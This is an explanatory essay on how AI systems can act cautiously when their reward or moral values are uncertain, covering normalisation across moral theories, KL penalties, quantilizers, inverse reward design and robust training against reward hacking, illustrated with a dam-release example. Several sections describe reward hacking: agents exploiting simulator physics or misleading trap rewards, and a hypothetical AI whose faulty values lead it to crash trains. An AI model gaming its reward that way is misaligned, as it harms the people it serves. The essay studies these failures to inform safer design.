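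Within a single theory, the unit of value is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with two people's preferences in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. From those preferences alone, we can't say that Alice gains twice as much from having coffee instead of tea as Bob gains from having beer instead of vodka. The same difficulty arises between moral theories, where philosophers call it the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

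One response is to look for something the theories agree on. If the farmers' view and the conservationists' view attach the same importance to a village's drinking water, the AI could measure everything else against that. But they may also attach the same importance to preventing floods, and the two comparisons can give different exchange rates. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once favoured this approach but abandoned it for that reason. He still holds that we should treat moral doubt much as we treat factual doubt, and his *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* defends this view against the objection that values can't be compared across theories. Jacob Ross proposed inferring the exchange rate from cases where it seems clear what an uncertain person should do. This could work, but only for someone who already trusts their judgement about acting under moral doubt.

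Another response is normalisation, which rescales each theory according to its own pattern of values. The simplest method sets each theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this along with a variant that uses the best option and the average one. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors argue for giving every theory the same variance across the options, because they think this comes closest to giving theories "equal say". MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, develop the proposal at book length. (This variance measures how much one theory's values differ between options. Brainard's measures how much one quantity differs between possibilities.)

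The methods can give different answers. Suppose the AI can use a field for crops, marsh or trees. It has 52% credence in a theory that values crops at 1 and the others at 0, and 48% credence in a theory that values marsh at 1, trees at 0.5 and crops at 0. Both theories already run from 0 to 1, so crops win under the simplest method, by 0.52 to 0.48. Giving the theories equal variance means dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.47 for the first and 0.41 for the second. Marsh then wins, by about 1.18 to 1.10.

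If trees become unavailable, the two variances are already equal and both methods choose crops. So the equal-variance method changes its choice between crops and marsh because of a third option that neither theory ranks above marsh. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong's account of his work on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, every normalisation has this kind of dependence unless it lets one theory determine the choice or passes up options that every theory ranks as better. He says that in a certain sense their search for a principled method failed.

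Giving theories equal say also has a moral drawback. A theory on which the options barely differ gets as much influence as one on which lives are at stake. But without normalisation, theories that use large numbers have the most influence. Armstrong's essay on Goodharting points out that an AI averaging many reward functions will put most of its effort into those that are easy to increase and not too improbable. A reward function multiplied by 100 and given a 1% probability carries the same weight as the original function held with certainty.

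An AI could avoid averaging across moral theories by ranking them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that satisfies the highest-ranked theory first and uses the others only to choose among the options that theory leaves open. In its example, stealing insulin is best under a utilitarian theory, while waiting is best under an absolute one. If the absolute theory ranks first, the planner can choose without a common unit for comparing the theories, but it will wait however many people the delay would harm. If the two theories rank equally, the planner needs some other way to choose.

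People may sometimes have no exchange rate between farms and birds for the AI to discover. Benavoli and colleagues note that companies usually train language models on data from people who must pick the better of two answers and can't call them incomparable. A reward function learned from such data will contain a definite exchange rate even if nobody holds one, and a variance calculated from that function will look just as definite.

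### Values that are missing or too improbable

Armstrong's defence of the robot assumed that each reward function was equally likely to be the favoured one. He doubts that this holds for human values, because they are complicated and learning methods tend to select simple explanations. An AI may therefore give the correct reward function a lower probability than a cruder substitute, or might omit it entirely. He considers this omission the most important problem, because averaging cannot protect a value that the AI has left out.

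The forum post *how to judge moral learning failure* suggests, as a remedy, never letting the probability of any plausible value fall below a fixed minimum. A commenter objects that the AI would keep making mistakes forever, because it would still give weight to values long after the evidence showed they were probably wrong. Its total regret would grow in proportion to the number of decisions. A minimum is therefore more attractive when an AI has little evidence than when it has a lot.

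A more pessimistic remedy is for the AI to judge each action by whichever possible value function rates it lowest. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a later essay by Armstrong, argues that this can waste a great deal of value. If one of the things that might matter is already in a terrible state, the AI will sacrifice nearly all the others for a tiny chance of improving it. The essay adds that any good reason for using the minimum must be some knowledge about dangers or trade-offs, which the AI could instead build into an average of the value functions. For example, it could count some things as necessary, so that losing them cancels most of the value of everything else.

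A reader replied with the example of a driver crossing a minefield, who should plan for the worst placement of the mines because an opponent placed them. Nobody chooses moral truths to harm an AI, but an AI that searches very thoroughly for high scores may find the errors in its own value function almost as reliably as an opponent would. The reply therefore has some force when the AI is powerful.

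Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines what happens when a value is missing altogether, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose two things matter equally, happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The AI can measure only happiness. If the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, its true value is their sum, 6. An AI that first uses the spare resources can raise happiness to about 3.58 without touching beauty, which raises the true value to 6.58. If it continues, every further gain in happiness reduces beauty. It ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true value of 4.25.

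If the world had started with 2 of each, the same AI would have improved it slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore rejects the idea that leaving out a value always ends badly. He argues instead that maximizing the incomplete measure eventually does worse than doing nothing if some omitted value is above its minimum today and every possible world where that value is at its minimum is worse than the present one. He finds this condition plausible for a world that is already at least somewhat balanced.

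Brainard's formula can't account for this reason to do less. The AI would do well to stop at 3.58, but it can't tell that from its uncertainty about happiness, and the variance might even be zero. Neth discusses stopping whenever things get worse, which requires somebody to notice the loss of a value that nobody could measure well enough to include.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very small error in an AI's values can lead to disaster. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, diverting one train at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both, which makes them crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so it will cause the crash if it is powerful enough to get what it wants. If people consider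 no outcome perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong value can let through an AI like this.

The theorem shows that such an AI could pass the test, but not how likely such an AI is. It also concerns an AI with a single value function. Suppose the AI at the junction instead averaged the faulty function and the human one, weighting each by its probability. The crash would then be worth the probability of the faulty function, while letting both trains go straight on would be worth 0.9 under either function. The AI would therefore avoid the crash as long as it gave human values a probability of more than 10%.

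## How AI methods damp action when the reward is uncertain

An AI that averages over its possible reward functions usually acts as boldly as one that is sure of the average, so developers who want more caution have to add it some other way. Some methods shrink the AI's response, much as Brainard's formula does. Others plan for the worst reward function in some set, which also leads to attenuation in most cases.

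### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to imitate text. They then train it to give answers that score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers commonly penalize the language model for drifting away from the version it started as, the reference model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual version, in which the score for an answer a is

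reward(a) − τ log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀(a) is its probability under the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the answers the trained model gives is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

This is the relative entropy that Hansen and Sargent use to compare models of the economy, applied here to two ways of behaving. The policy with the highest average score is

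π(a) = π₀(a) exp(reward(a)/τ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Without a penalty, the model would always give the first.

| Penalty strength τ | Chance of the better answer, if the reference gives it 50% of the time | Chance of the better answer, if the reference gives it 10% of the time |
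|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 98% |

This is attenuation towards a customary way of acting, as when Sack's Federal Reserve stays close to its historical rule. The last column shows the drawback of a strong penalty, which keeps the trained model poor if the reference model is poor, even when the reward is accurate.

The comparison with Brainard is an inference, but with one kind of reference policy the match is exact. Take the bank that faces inflation 10 tenths above target, and suppose it knows that each interest-rate step removes 2 tenths. Its reward is minus the squared miss. If its reference policy is a bell curve centred on zero steps with a variance of 25, and τ is 50, the best penalized policy is a bell curve centred on 4 steps, Brainard's answer. In general, the average action is

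kx/(k² + τ/2V)

where V is the variance of the reference policy. This is Brainard's formula with τ/2V in place of s². But s² measures the bank's doubt about its instrument, while a developer chooses τ, often by trial and error, and the same τ then applies to answers the reward model judges well and answers it judges badly.

### An opponent who alters the reward

The KL penalty is also a form of worst-case planning. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that the best penalized policy is the best policy against an imagined opponent who alters the reward. The opponent may subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each answer, as long as

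Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

Because of the exponential, a reduction uses more of this budget than an equal increase gives back. The opponent must therefore raise the reward for one answer to lower it for another. Its most damaging choice is Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which equals the penalty.

In the two-answer example, with an even reference and τ at 0.1, the model gives the better answer 95% of the time. The opponent lowers the reward for that answer by 0.064 and raises the other by 0.236. Both are then worth about 1.036, so the model cannot gain by changing its mixture. If the model always gave the better answer, the opponent could cut that answer's reward by 0.069, to 1.031, so the mixture guarantees a slightly higher value.

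In many of the economic examples, planning for the worst case meant doing more, because the opponent added to whatever disturbance the bank left uncorrected. Here the opponent can do more harm the further the model moves from the reference. If the model copies the reference exactly, log(π/π₀) is zero for every answer, and no change within the budget can lower the average reward. Robustness therefore pulls the model towards the reference. The error grows with the size of the move, as in Brainard's model.

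This relies on the assumption, built into the opponent's budget, that the stated reward does not on average overrate the reference model's usual behaviour. If that behaviour is harmful in a way the reward model does not penalise, staying close to it gives no protection.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated the game in a small grid world where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. On the square next to the pill, the opponent lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A strongly penalized agent could withstand larger changes to the reward, but its guaranteed reward was lower. With a weak penalty, the agent acted almost as if the reward were certain.

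### Errors too large for the penalty

A model can sometimes raise its average reward enormously while hardly moving away from the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how quickly very large errors in the reward model become rare. If they become rare quickly, as with a bell curve (light-tailed errors), loosening the penalty can make the trained model as useful as one likes. If they become rare slowly (heavy-tailed errors), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

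Suppose the model switches a small share of its answers to ones that the reward model greatly overrates. The light-tailed errors below follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors exceed x with probability 1/x².

| Errors | Minimum size of the error | Chance under the reference | Share of answers switched | Gain in average reward, at least | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
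| Light-tailed | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the gain rises while the divergence falls, so no value of τ is large enough to stop the model. At least 99.9% of its answers are unchanged, so it is also no more useful than before.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models by searching for high-scoring text, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future rewards may differ, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A reward based on money earned or page views, for example, could easily have heavy tails.

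### Choosing at random from the better actions

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits this problem directly. It ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from the best ones, such as the top 10%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it formally, starting from a base distribution of actions, such as what a competent person would do. The quantilizer draws from the top share q of this distribution by expected value, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities.

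No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas picking the apple with the highest score might turn up the rotten one.

Cross and colleagues' railway junction example shows how this differs from a KL penalty. The AI values a crash at 1 and letting both trains go straight at 0.9. Suppose a human operator lets both trains go straight 80% of the time, diverts one of them in nearly all other cases, and causes a crash once in 100,000 decisions. Suppose also that the AI's error grows.

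| Value the AI gives to a crash | Chance of a crash, KL penalty with τ = 0.1 | Chance of a crash, quantilizer with q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 42% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

A large enough error in the reward overwhelms the KL penalty, because an action's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so the size of the error doesn't matter. But the quantilizer is still ten times as likely as the operator to cause a crash, and would cause about one over 10,000 decisions.

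Best-of-n sampling is a closely related method already used with language models. The reference model generates n answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. The distribution of selected answers has a KL divergence from the reference model of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 when n is 10, and no answer is more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model.

Quantilizing is a form of attenuation that doesn't estimate uncertainty, since q stays the same however good or bad the reward is. It also depends entirely on the base distribution. If all four settings of the switches were equally likely under that distribution, the quantilizer would cause a crash every time, because the crash would fill the whole top 10%. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution should come from. Cross and colleagues still prefer designs of this kind to relying only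 on training before deployment.

### A stated reward as evidence

None of these methods addresses why the reward might be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from one common reason, that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value.

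Their robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a function if the resulting behaviour was good in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good the robot thinks the designer is at designing rewards. If there was no lava in training, her choice of reward is equally likely whether the true reward heavily penalizes lava, ignores it or favours it. The robot should therefore remain unsure about lava while being fairly confident about grass.

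The robot still needs a way to turn uncertainty about the reward into cautious action. Averaging over the possible reward functions would discard that uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of them and plan for the worst one. Their method is therefore worst-case planning over values, with a Bayesian step to determine which values are plausible.

The worst case depends on what the robot compares its options with. Suppose a short cut saves 5 points but crosses one square of lava, which might be worth −10, 0 or 10. Compared with the detour, the short cut is worth −5, 5 or 15, so its worst case is −5 and the robot takes the detour. If the robot instead compares the detour with the short cut, the detour is worth 5, −5 or −15, so its worst case is −15 and the robot crosses the lava. Somebody has to choose the reference point, just as somebody has to define the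 status quo for a central bank.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average conditions in training, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. They also found it safer to choose the worst reward function separately for each step than once for the whole journey, because a small sample of reward functions seldom includes one that gives everything a low reward.

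In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of ground. It reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often did not. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. It still avoided lava well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. When her reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

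The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer would solve this problem, as it did in the off-switch game. Later work, including *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), kept the same assumption about designers. The 2023 paper describes several ways to plan cautiously with the resulting uncertainty, still including comparison with a baseline.

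### Training for the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to assume that the true reward lies within some distance of the stated one, and to train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case reward within that distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance as an angle. It describes a policy by a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in the space of these lists, and two reward functions at an angle of zero rank all policies the same way.

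If the true reward may be up to θ degrees away from the stated one, the policy with the best worst case maximizes

(part of the behaviour along the stated reward) − tan θ × (part at right angles to it)

The second part is behaviour that doesn't affect the stated reward but might lower the true reward. Suppose policy A has 10 units along the stated reward and 3 at right angles to it, while policy B has 12 and 8. B is better if θ is 10 degrees (10.6 to 9.5), but A is better if θ is 30 degrees (8.3 to 7.4). More doubt about the reward therefore leads the AI to give up some of the stated reward, even without a reference model.

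Karwowski and colleagues also derived a simpler method, stopping training early. As training continues, each change in behaviour usually brings a smaller gain in the stated reward. The developer stops when the gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times the size of the reward function. When θ is 30 degrees, this threshold is half the gain per unit of change that is possible when behaviour changes directly along the stated reward.

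One study tested early stopping in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Under ordinary training, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training when going further would hurt under only the least favourable of the possible true rewards and would help under most of the others. Critics of robust control have long objected to giving up gains in most cases to guard against the worst one.

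The guarantee also depends on θ. If the developer sets θ too high, training stops sooner than necessary, and if θ is too low, the result can be as bad as without early stopping.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, brought this approach back to a reference policy. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the stated reward when the AI follows that policy. In other places the two may be completely unrelated. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had used the same assumption in 2025 for a method called ORPO, which maximizes the stated reward minus a penalty for visiting situations more or less often than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues instead worked out the worst reward that fits the assumption. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the guaranteed improvement over the reference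 policy is

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the average stated reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared proportional change in how often the AI takes each action.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four actions, and the stated reward is 1 for two of them and −1 for the others. If r is 0.4, an AI that chooses equally between the two actions with stated reward 1 has m = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty disappears and it is sure to improve by 0.4. If it always chooses one of them, m is still 1 but χ² is 3, and the worst case is a loss of 0.9. The AI can move far from the reference policy toward actions with higher stated reward, but it loses its guarantee of improvement if it chooses only one of two actions with the same stated reward.

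In five tests, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and language-model training, this method had better worst-case results than ORPO and was competitive on the true reward. In the traffic test, the stated reward measured the cars' speed, while the true reward measured commuting time. In the language-model test, the stated reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from a model with 8 billion. A rival method that used an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference in the language-model test.

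A method trained for the worst case should win on worst-case results. In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations, and their method usually had a higher average and a smaller spread than ORPO. But nobody has a principled way to choose r, and they picked values from 0.3 to 0.9 for different tasks by trying several. They also had to leave out situations that the reference policy never visits, because the worst case there is unlimited. The method guarantees an improvement over the reference policy, which may be of little use if that policy is bad.

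### Discounting doubtful rewards

The closest recent method to Brainard's principle is in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), from April. It estimates how uncertain the value of each action is and divides by that uncertainty:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m is the standard deviation of five estimates that the agent learns separately, and σ_h is the standard deviation of people's ratings of the action. With Singha's settings, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h, so an action worth 4 gets a score of 4/3 when both standard deviations are 1.

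An agent in a 10-by-10 grid could earn 10 by reaching a goal, but three traps along the way paid a misleading reward of 4. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learning agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three established methods for cautious or constrained learning did no better than the standard agent.

A smaller grid with one trap showed which parts of the method mattered:

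| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2 |
| Estimates both uncertainties but does not discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for disagreement among raters only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among its own estimates only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Information about the uncertainty helped little unless the agent acted on it. In a simulated walking task, standard agents reached scores of about 350 by exploiting quirks of the physics, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, which Singha took to represent stable walking.

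These results are weaker evidence that the agent did its job. In the small grid, its true return was −4.0, much better than the standard agent's −19.8. But with a penalty of 0.1 a step, an agent that wandered for all 40 steps of an episode without reaching anything would also score −4.0. Singha reports that the agent learned to reach the goal, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The raters were also simulated, and one of them was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the agent received a warning exactly where the reward was wrong. Real raters might all make the same mistake, in which case they would agree and the agent would get no warning.

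Another weakness is that the formula's ranking of actions depends on the units of reward, whereas Brainard's reduction is the same whatever units the bank uses. The action with a score of 4/3 beats a certain reward of 1, but if we multiply every reward by 10, its score becomes 40/21, or about 1.9, and it loses to a certain 10. The division also makes a loss look smaller the more uncertain it is. An action worth −6 with both standard deviations at 1 scores −2, which beats a certain loss of 3.

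Singha warns that uncertainty estimates can be badly calibrated and that the resulting errors may be hard to detect. If all the members of an ensemble have learned from the same faulty reward, they may agree on a wrong value, and the discount for uncertainty then disappears even though the agent still needs it.

### Crawling across a bridge

A fixed level of caution becomes wasteful as an agent learns. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) lets the agent's caution shrink with its uncertainty, although that uncertainty is about the environment rather than the reward. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible environments and plans against an opponent who can shift the outcomes. The opponent's budget is proportional to the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the environments are equally likely and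 zero when the agent is sure which one it is in.

In one example, an agent is trying to cross a bridge. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the other side and −1,000 for falling off. Crawling subtracts 20 from its reward and always gets it across. Sprinting subtracts 1 but gets it across only if conditions are safe.

| Confidence that conditions are safe | Sprint, average value | Crawl, average value | Sprint, with the opponent | Crawl, with the opponent |
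|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −451 | 80 | −1,001 | −682 |
| 85% | −66 | 80 | −531 | −385 |
| 98.3% | 80 | 80 | −16 | −16 |
| 99% | 88 | 80 | 26 | 18 |

The agent crawls until it is about 98.3% sure that conditions are safe, and then sprints. An agent without its special caution, which simply maximized expected reward, would switch at the same point, because the opponent lowers the value of both actions equally. The high threshold comes entirely from the penalty for falling.

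Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge that their robustness setting doesn't affect the threshold here, and that it would if the two actions were subject to different amounts of doubt. The opponent in their example can throw even a crawling agent off the bridge, although crawling is safe in both environments the agent considers possible. If the opponent couldn't affect crawling, just as it can't affect the status quo in the economists' theorems about doing nothing, robustness would produce real attenuation, and the agent would keep crawling until it was about 99.8% sure.

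The paper calculates these values from formulas and includes no experiments with learning agents. It proves that the agent's value always lies between that of a permanently cautious agent and the average value it could get if it knew which environment it was in. It also proves that the agent's value approaches the best possible value as the agent learns, provided its experience keeps distinguishing the environments.

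Ganguly and Křetínský limit the opponent by Wasserstein distance rather than KL divergence, and they explain why with a second example. An agent near a cliff has an expected value of 57.5, and its model gives a fall zero probability. An opponent limited by KL divergence can't give any probability to an event that has zero probability in the agent's model, so the worst case it can produce is −3.4. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability the opponent moves and how far. With the same numerical limit of 0.25, an opponent limited this way can raise the chance of a fall to 40%, for a worst case of −345.

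## A worked case of an AI acting before its values are settled

The AI at the dam has to set the gates this morning, and nobody has told it how much the river's fish matter. It releases water in blocks of 20 megalitres a day. Farmers and conservationists agree that the release should do 10 points' worth of good. Each block contributes 1 point on one moral view and 3 on another, because the water also keeps fish alive in the pools below the dam. The AI gives the two views equal odds. Overshooting the 10 points is as bad as falling short by the same amount, because surplus water drowns nests.

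This case uses the numbers from the example of the debt to the birds, where moral doubt multiplied the action inside a squared loss. The certainty-equivalent release is 5 blocks, or 100 megalitres, and the release with the lowest average loss is 4 blocks, or 80 megalitres. Under most other doubts about value, an AI that minimises average loss would still release 100 megalitres, so the case starts from the conditions most favourable to Brainard attenuation. Everything that follows about the dam is an inference from the economists' models.

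### What counts as leaving the river alone

The figure of 80 megalitres depends on using a release of zero as the baseline. But the gates are already releasing 120 megalitres a day under a schedule from early summer, and the operators' last instruction, sent in a wet week in spring, was to release 40. Zero, 120 and 40 could each count as "leaving things as they are".

Suppose the moral views all agree that water released at the baseline is worth 2 points a block, and disagree only about the worth of a change from it. The AI's uncertainty is then smallest when it keeps the release at the baseline, just as the Federal Reserve's uncertainty in Sack's analysis is smallest when it follows its historical rule. The best release is four-fifths of the certainty-equivalent release plus one-fifth of the baseline.

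| Baseline | Baseline release (megalitres) | Damped release (megalitres) | Squared miss at the baseline, at 2 points a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Follow the last instruction | 40 | 88 | 36 |
| Keep today's schedule | 120 | 104 | 4 |

Three AIs with the same doubts and the same formula but different starting points would set the gates differently. The one that starts from today's schedule ends up above 100, so its response counts as aggressive by the usual benchmark, even though it cuts the flow. An AI that wanted the best guarantee and followed the do-nothing theorem would stay at its starting point of 0, 40 or 120.

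The case for a baseline rests on knowing its consequences well, which favors today's release schedule over releasing nothing. Farmers planted for today's schedule, and people have watched what it does to the pools. Releasing nothing looks like the natural zero only because the dial starts there. If nobody has seen the river with the gates shut in a dry summer, people know less about the consequences of that setting than of any other.

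Its weakness is that the AI may have written the schedule itself. If the AI starts from zero and treats each day's release as the next day's baseline, repeating the central bank's partial adjustment brings it to 99.2 megalitres by the third day. It is no longer cautious, although nobody has told it anything about fish. A central bank can defend such a sequence because it learns something about the effects of interest rates from each day's rate, but the AI doesn't learn how much a fish is worth by releasing 80 megalitres for a day. The baseline should therefore move only when people with authority over the dam accept a new release.

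The last instruction is at least evidence of what somebody wanted, though it is old. OpenAI addresses an everyday version of this problem in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version includes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Ordering the cake immediately ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright gives it too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait a little before deciding. By the same reasoning, the AI at the dam should ask whether the operators meant their 40 megalitres to apply in a drought.

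### Harm that grows during the wait

Asking takes time, and the pools are shrinking. Suppose any shortfall grows by 10% a day until the operators answer, while surplus water drains away and its harm doesn't grow. Suppose also that the AI must pick one release now and keep to it until then. If a shortfall has grown by a factor G when the answer comes, its squared miss has grown by G², and the average loss from releasing r blocks is

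½[G²(10 − r)² + (3r − 10)²]

The first term is the shortfall if a block is worth 1 point, and the second is the surplus if it is worth 3. The best release is

r = (10G² + 30)/(G² + 9)

| Days until the operators answer | Growth of a shortfall | Best release (megalitres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 82 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 89 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 106 |
| 14 | 3.80 | 149 |

An AI that was sure each block was worth 2 points would release 100 megalitres in every row. The uncertain AI releases more than that once a shortfall grows by about 73%, which takes just under six days. Its moral doubt is the same throughout, but is a reason to release less when an answer is due tomorrow and more when it is due in a week.

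By then inaction is the riskier choice, because an AI that kept the gates shut for the week would have an average loss of 380, compared with 59 for the best release.

The economists Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen (2022) applied robust control to this kind of problem in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*. Their planner is unsure how emissions build up in the atmosphere, how much warming they cause and how much damage the warming does. The more the planner dislikes uncertainty, the less carbon it is willing to emit. Whether this is attenuation again depends on the baseline, because cutting emissions means doing less of something whose effects are uncertain, but it also means intervening more through climate policy.

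In *Epidemic Responses Under Uncertainty*, Barnett, Greg Buchak and Constantine Yannelis (2023) found that doubt about how contagious and deadly a disease is led their planner to impose stricter and longer quarantines, while doubt about the economic cost of quarantine led to looser ones. The net effect of uncertainty was a stronger response, because an underestimated epidemic grows out of control and kills people, whereas much of the economic damage from an excessive quarantine is temporary.

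So the AI needs to know which of its possible mistakes would do more harm over time. If the harm from a surplus grew by 10% a day instead, because the extra water was washing away the last nesting colony on the river, the best release for a week's wait would be about 70 megalitres. The calculation also assumes that the AI can't adjust the gates before it hears back. If it can, the harm from a shortfall has less time to grow between decisions, and the best release is closer to 80.

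### Ten gates and one mistake

Now suppose the dam has many gates and a separate copy of the AI runs each one. The copies agree to share the release equally. If each copy's error about the worth of a block were independent of the others, the errors would partly cancel, as with the interest rate and the tax. With n copies releasing r/n blocks each, the variance is n × s²(r/n)², or s²r²/n, and the best total release is

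r = kx/(k² + s²/n)

If all the copies make the same error, nothing cancels, and n drops out of the formula.

| Copies | Best total release, independent errors (megalitres) | Average loss, independent errors | Best total release, one shared error (megalitres) | Average loss, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 89 | 11.1 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 98 | 2.4 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 |

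Errors about the riverbed under each gate might well be independent, but errors about the worth of a fish would not be if the copies run on the same trained network. Whatever led one copy to undervalue fish would have led them all to. This is an inference, but Anthropic gives its premise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Anthropic warns there that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

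Even a small correlation between the copies' errors sharply limits how much adding copies helps. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies provide no more information than ten independent ones. If ten copies wrongly assumed their errors were independent, they would release 98 megalitres instead of 80. That is a moderate error, but they would misjudge their average loss far more, expecting 2.4 and incurring 23.9. Because their errors are correlated, a vote among the copies on how much fish matter is close to worthless as evidence, however lopsided the result.

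Copies can also fail to coordinate. If each of ten sees the whole shortage and releases its own careful 80 megalitres, the river gets 800. Damping each copy's release doesn't prevent this, because the limit has to apply to the total. OpenAI has moved some way towards such a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the October Model Spec with the previous version and points to a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). That would stop a copy from splitting a forbidden release among its helpers, but it wouldn't stop ten well-meaning copies from releasing too much between them, because none of them is evading a restriction.

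### Farmers who plan around the AI

So far the example has assumed that the river's users simply wait for their water. If they know that the AI covers only 80% of any shortage it sees, they can expect to end up 2 points short, and they may fill their tanks before the shortage begins. If they take one extra point of water for each point they expect to lose, the AI's caution defeats itself, as the central bank's did.

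People who fear a shortage often take more than they expect to lose. If they take h points' worth for each point of shortfall they expect, the shortfall settles at 2/(1 − 0.2h).

| Hoarding per point of expected shortfall (h) | Final shortfall (points) | Release (megalitres) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 100 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 133 | 55.6 |

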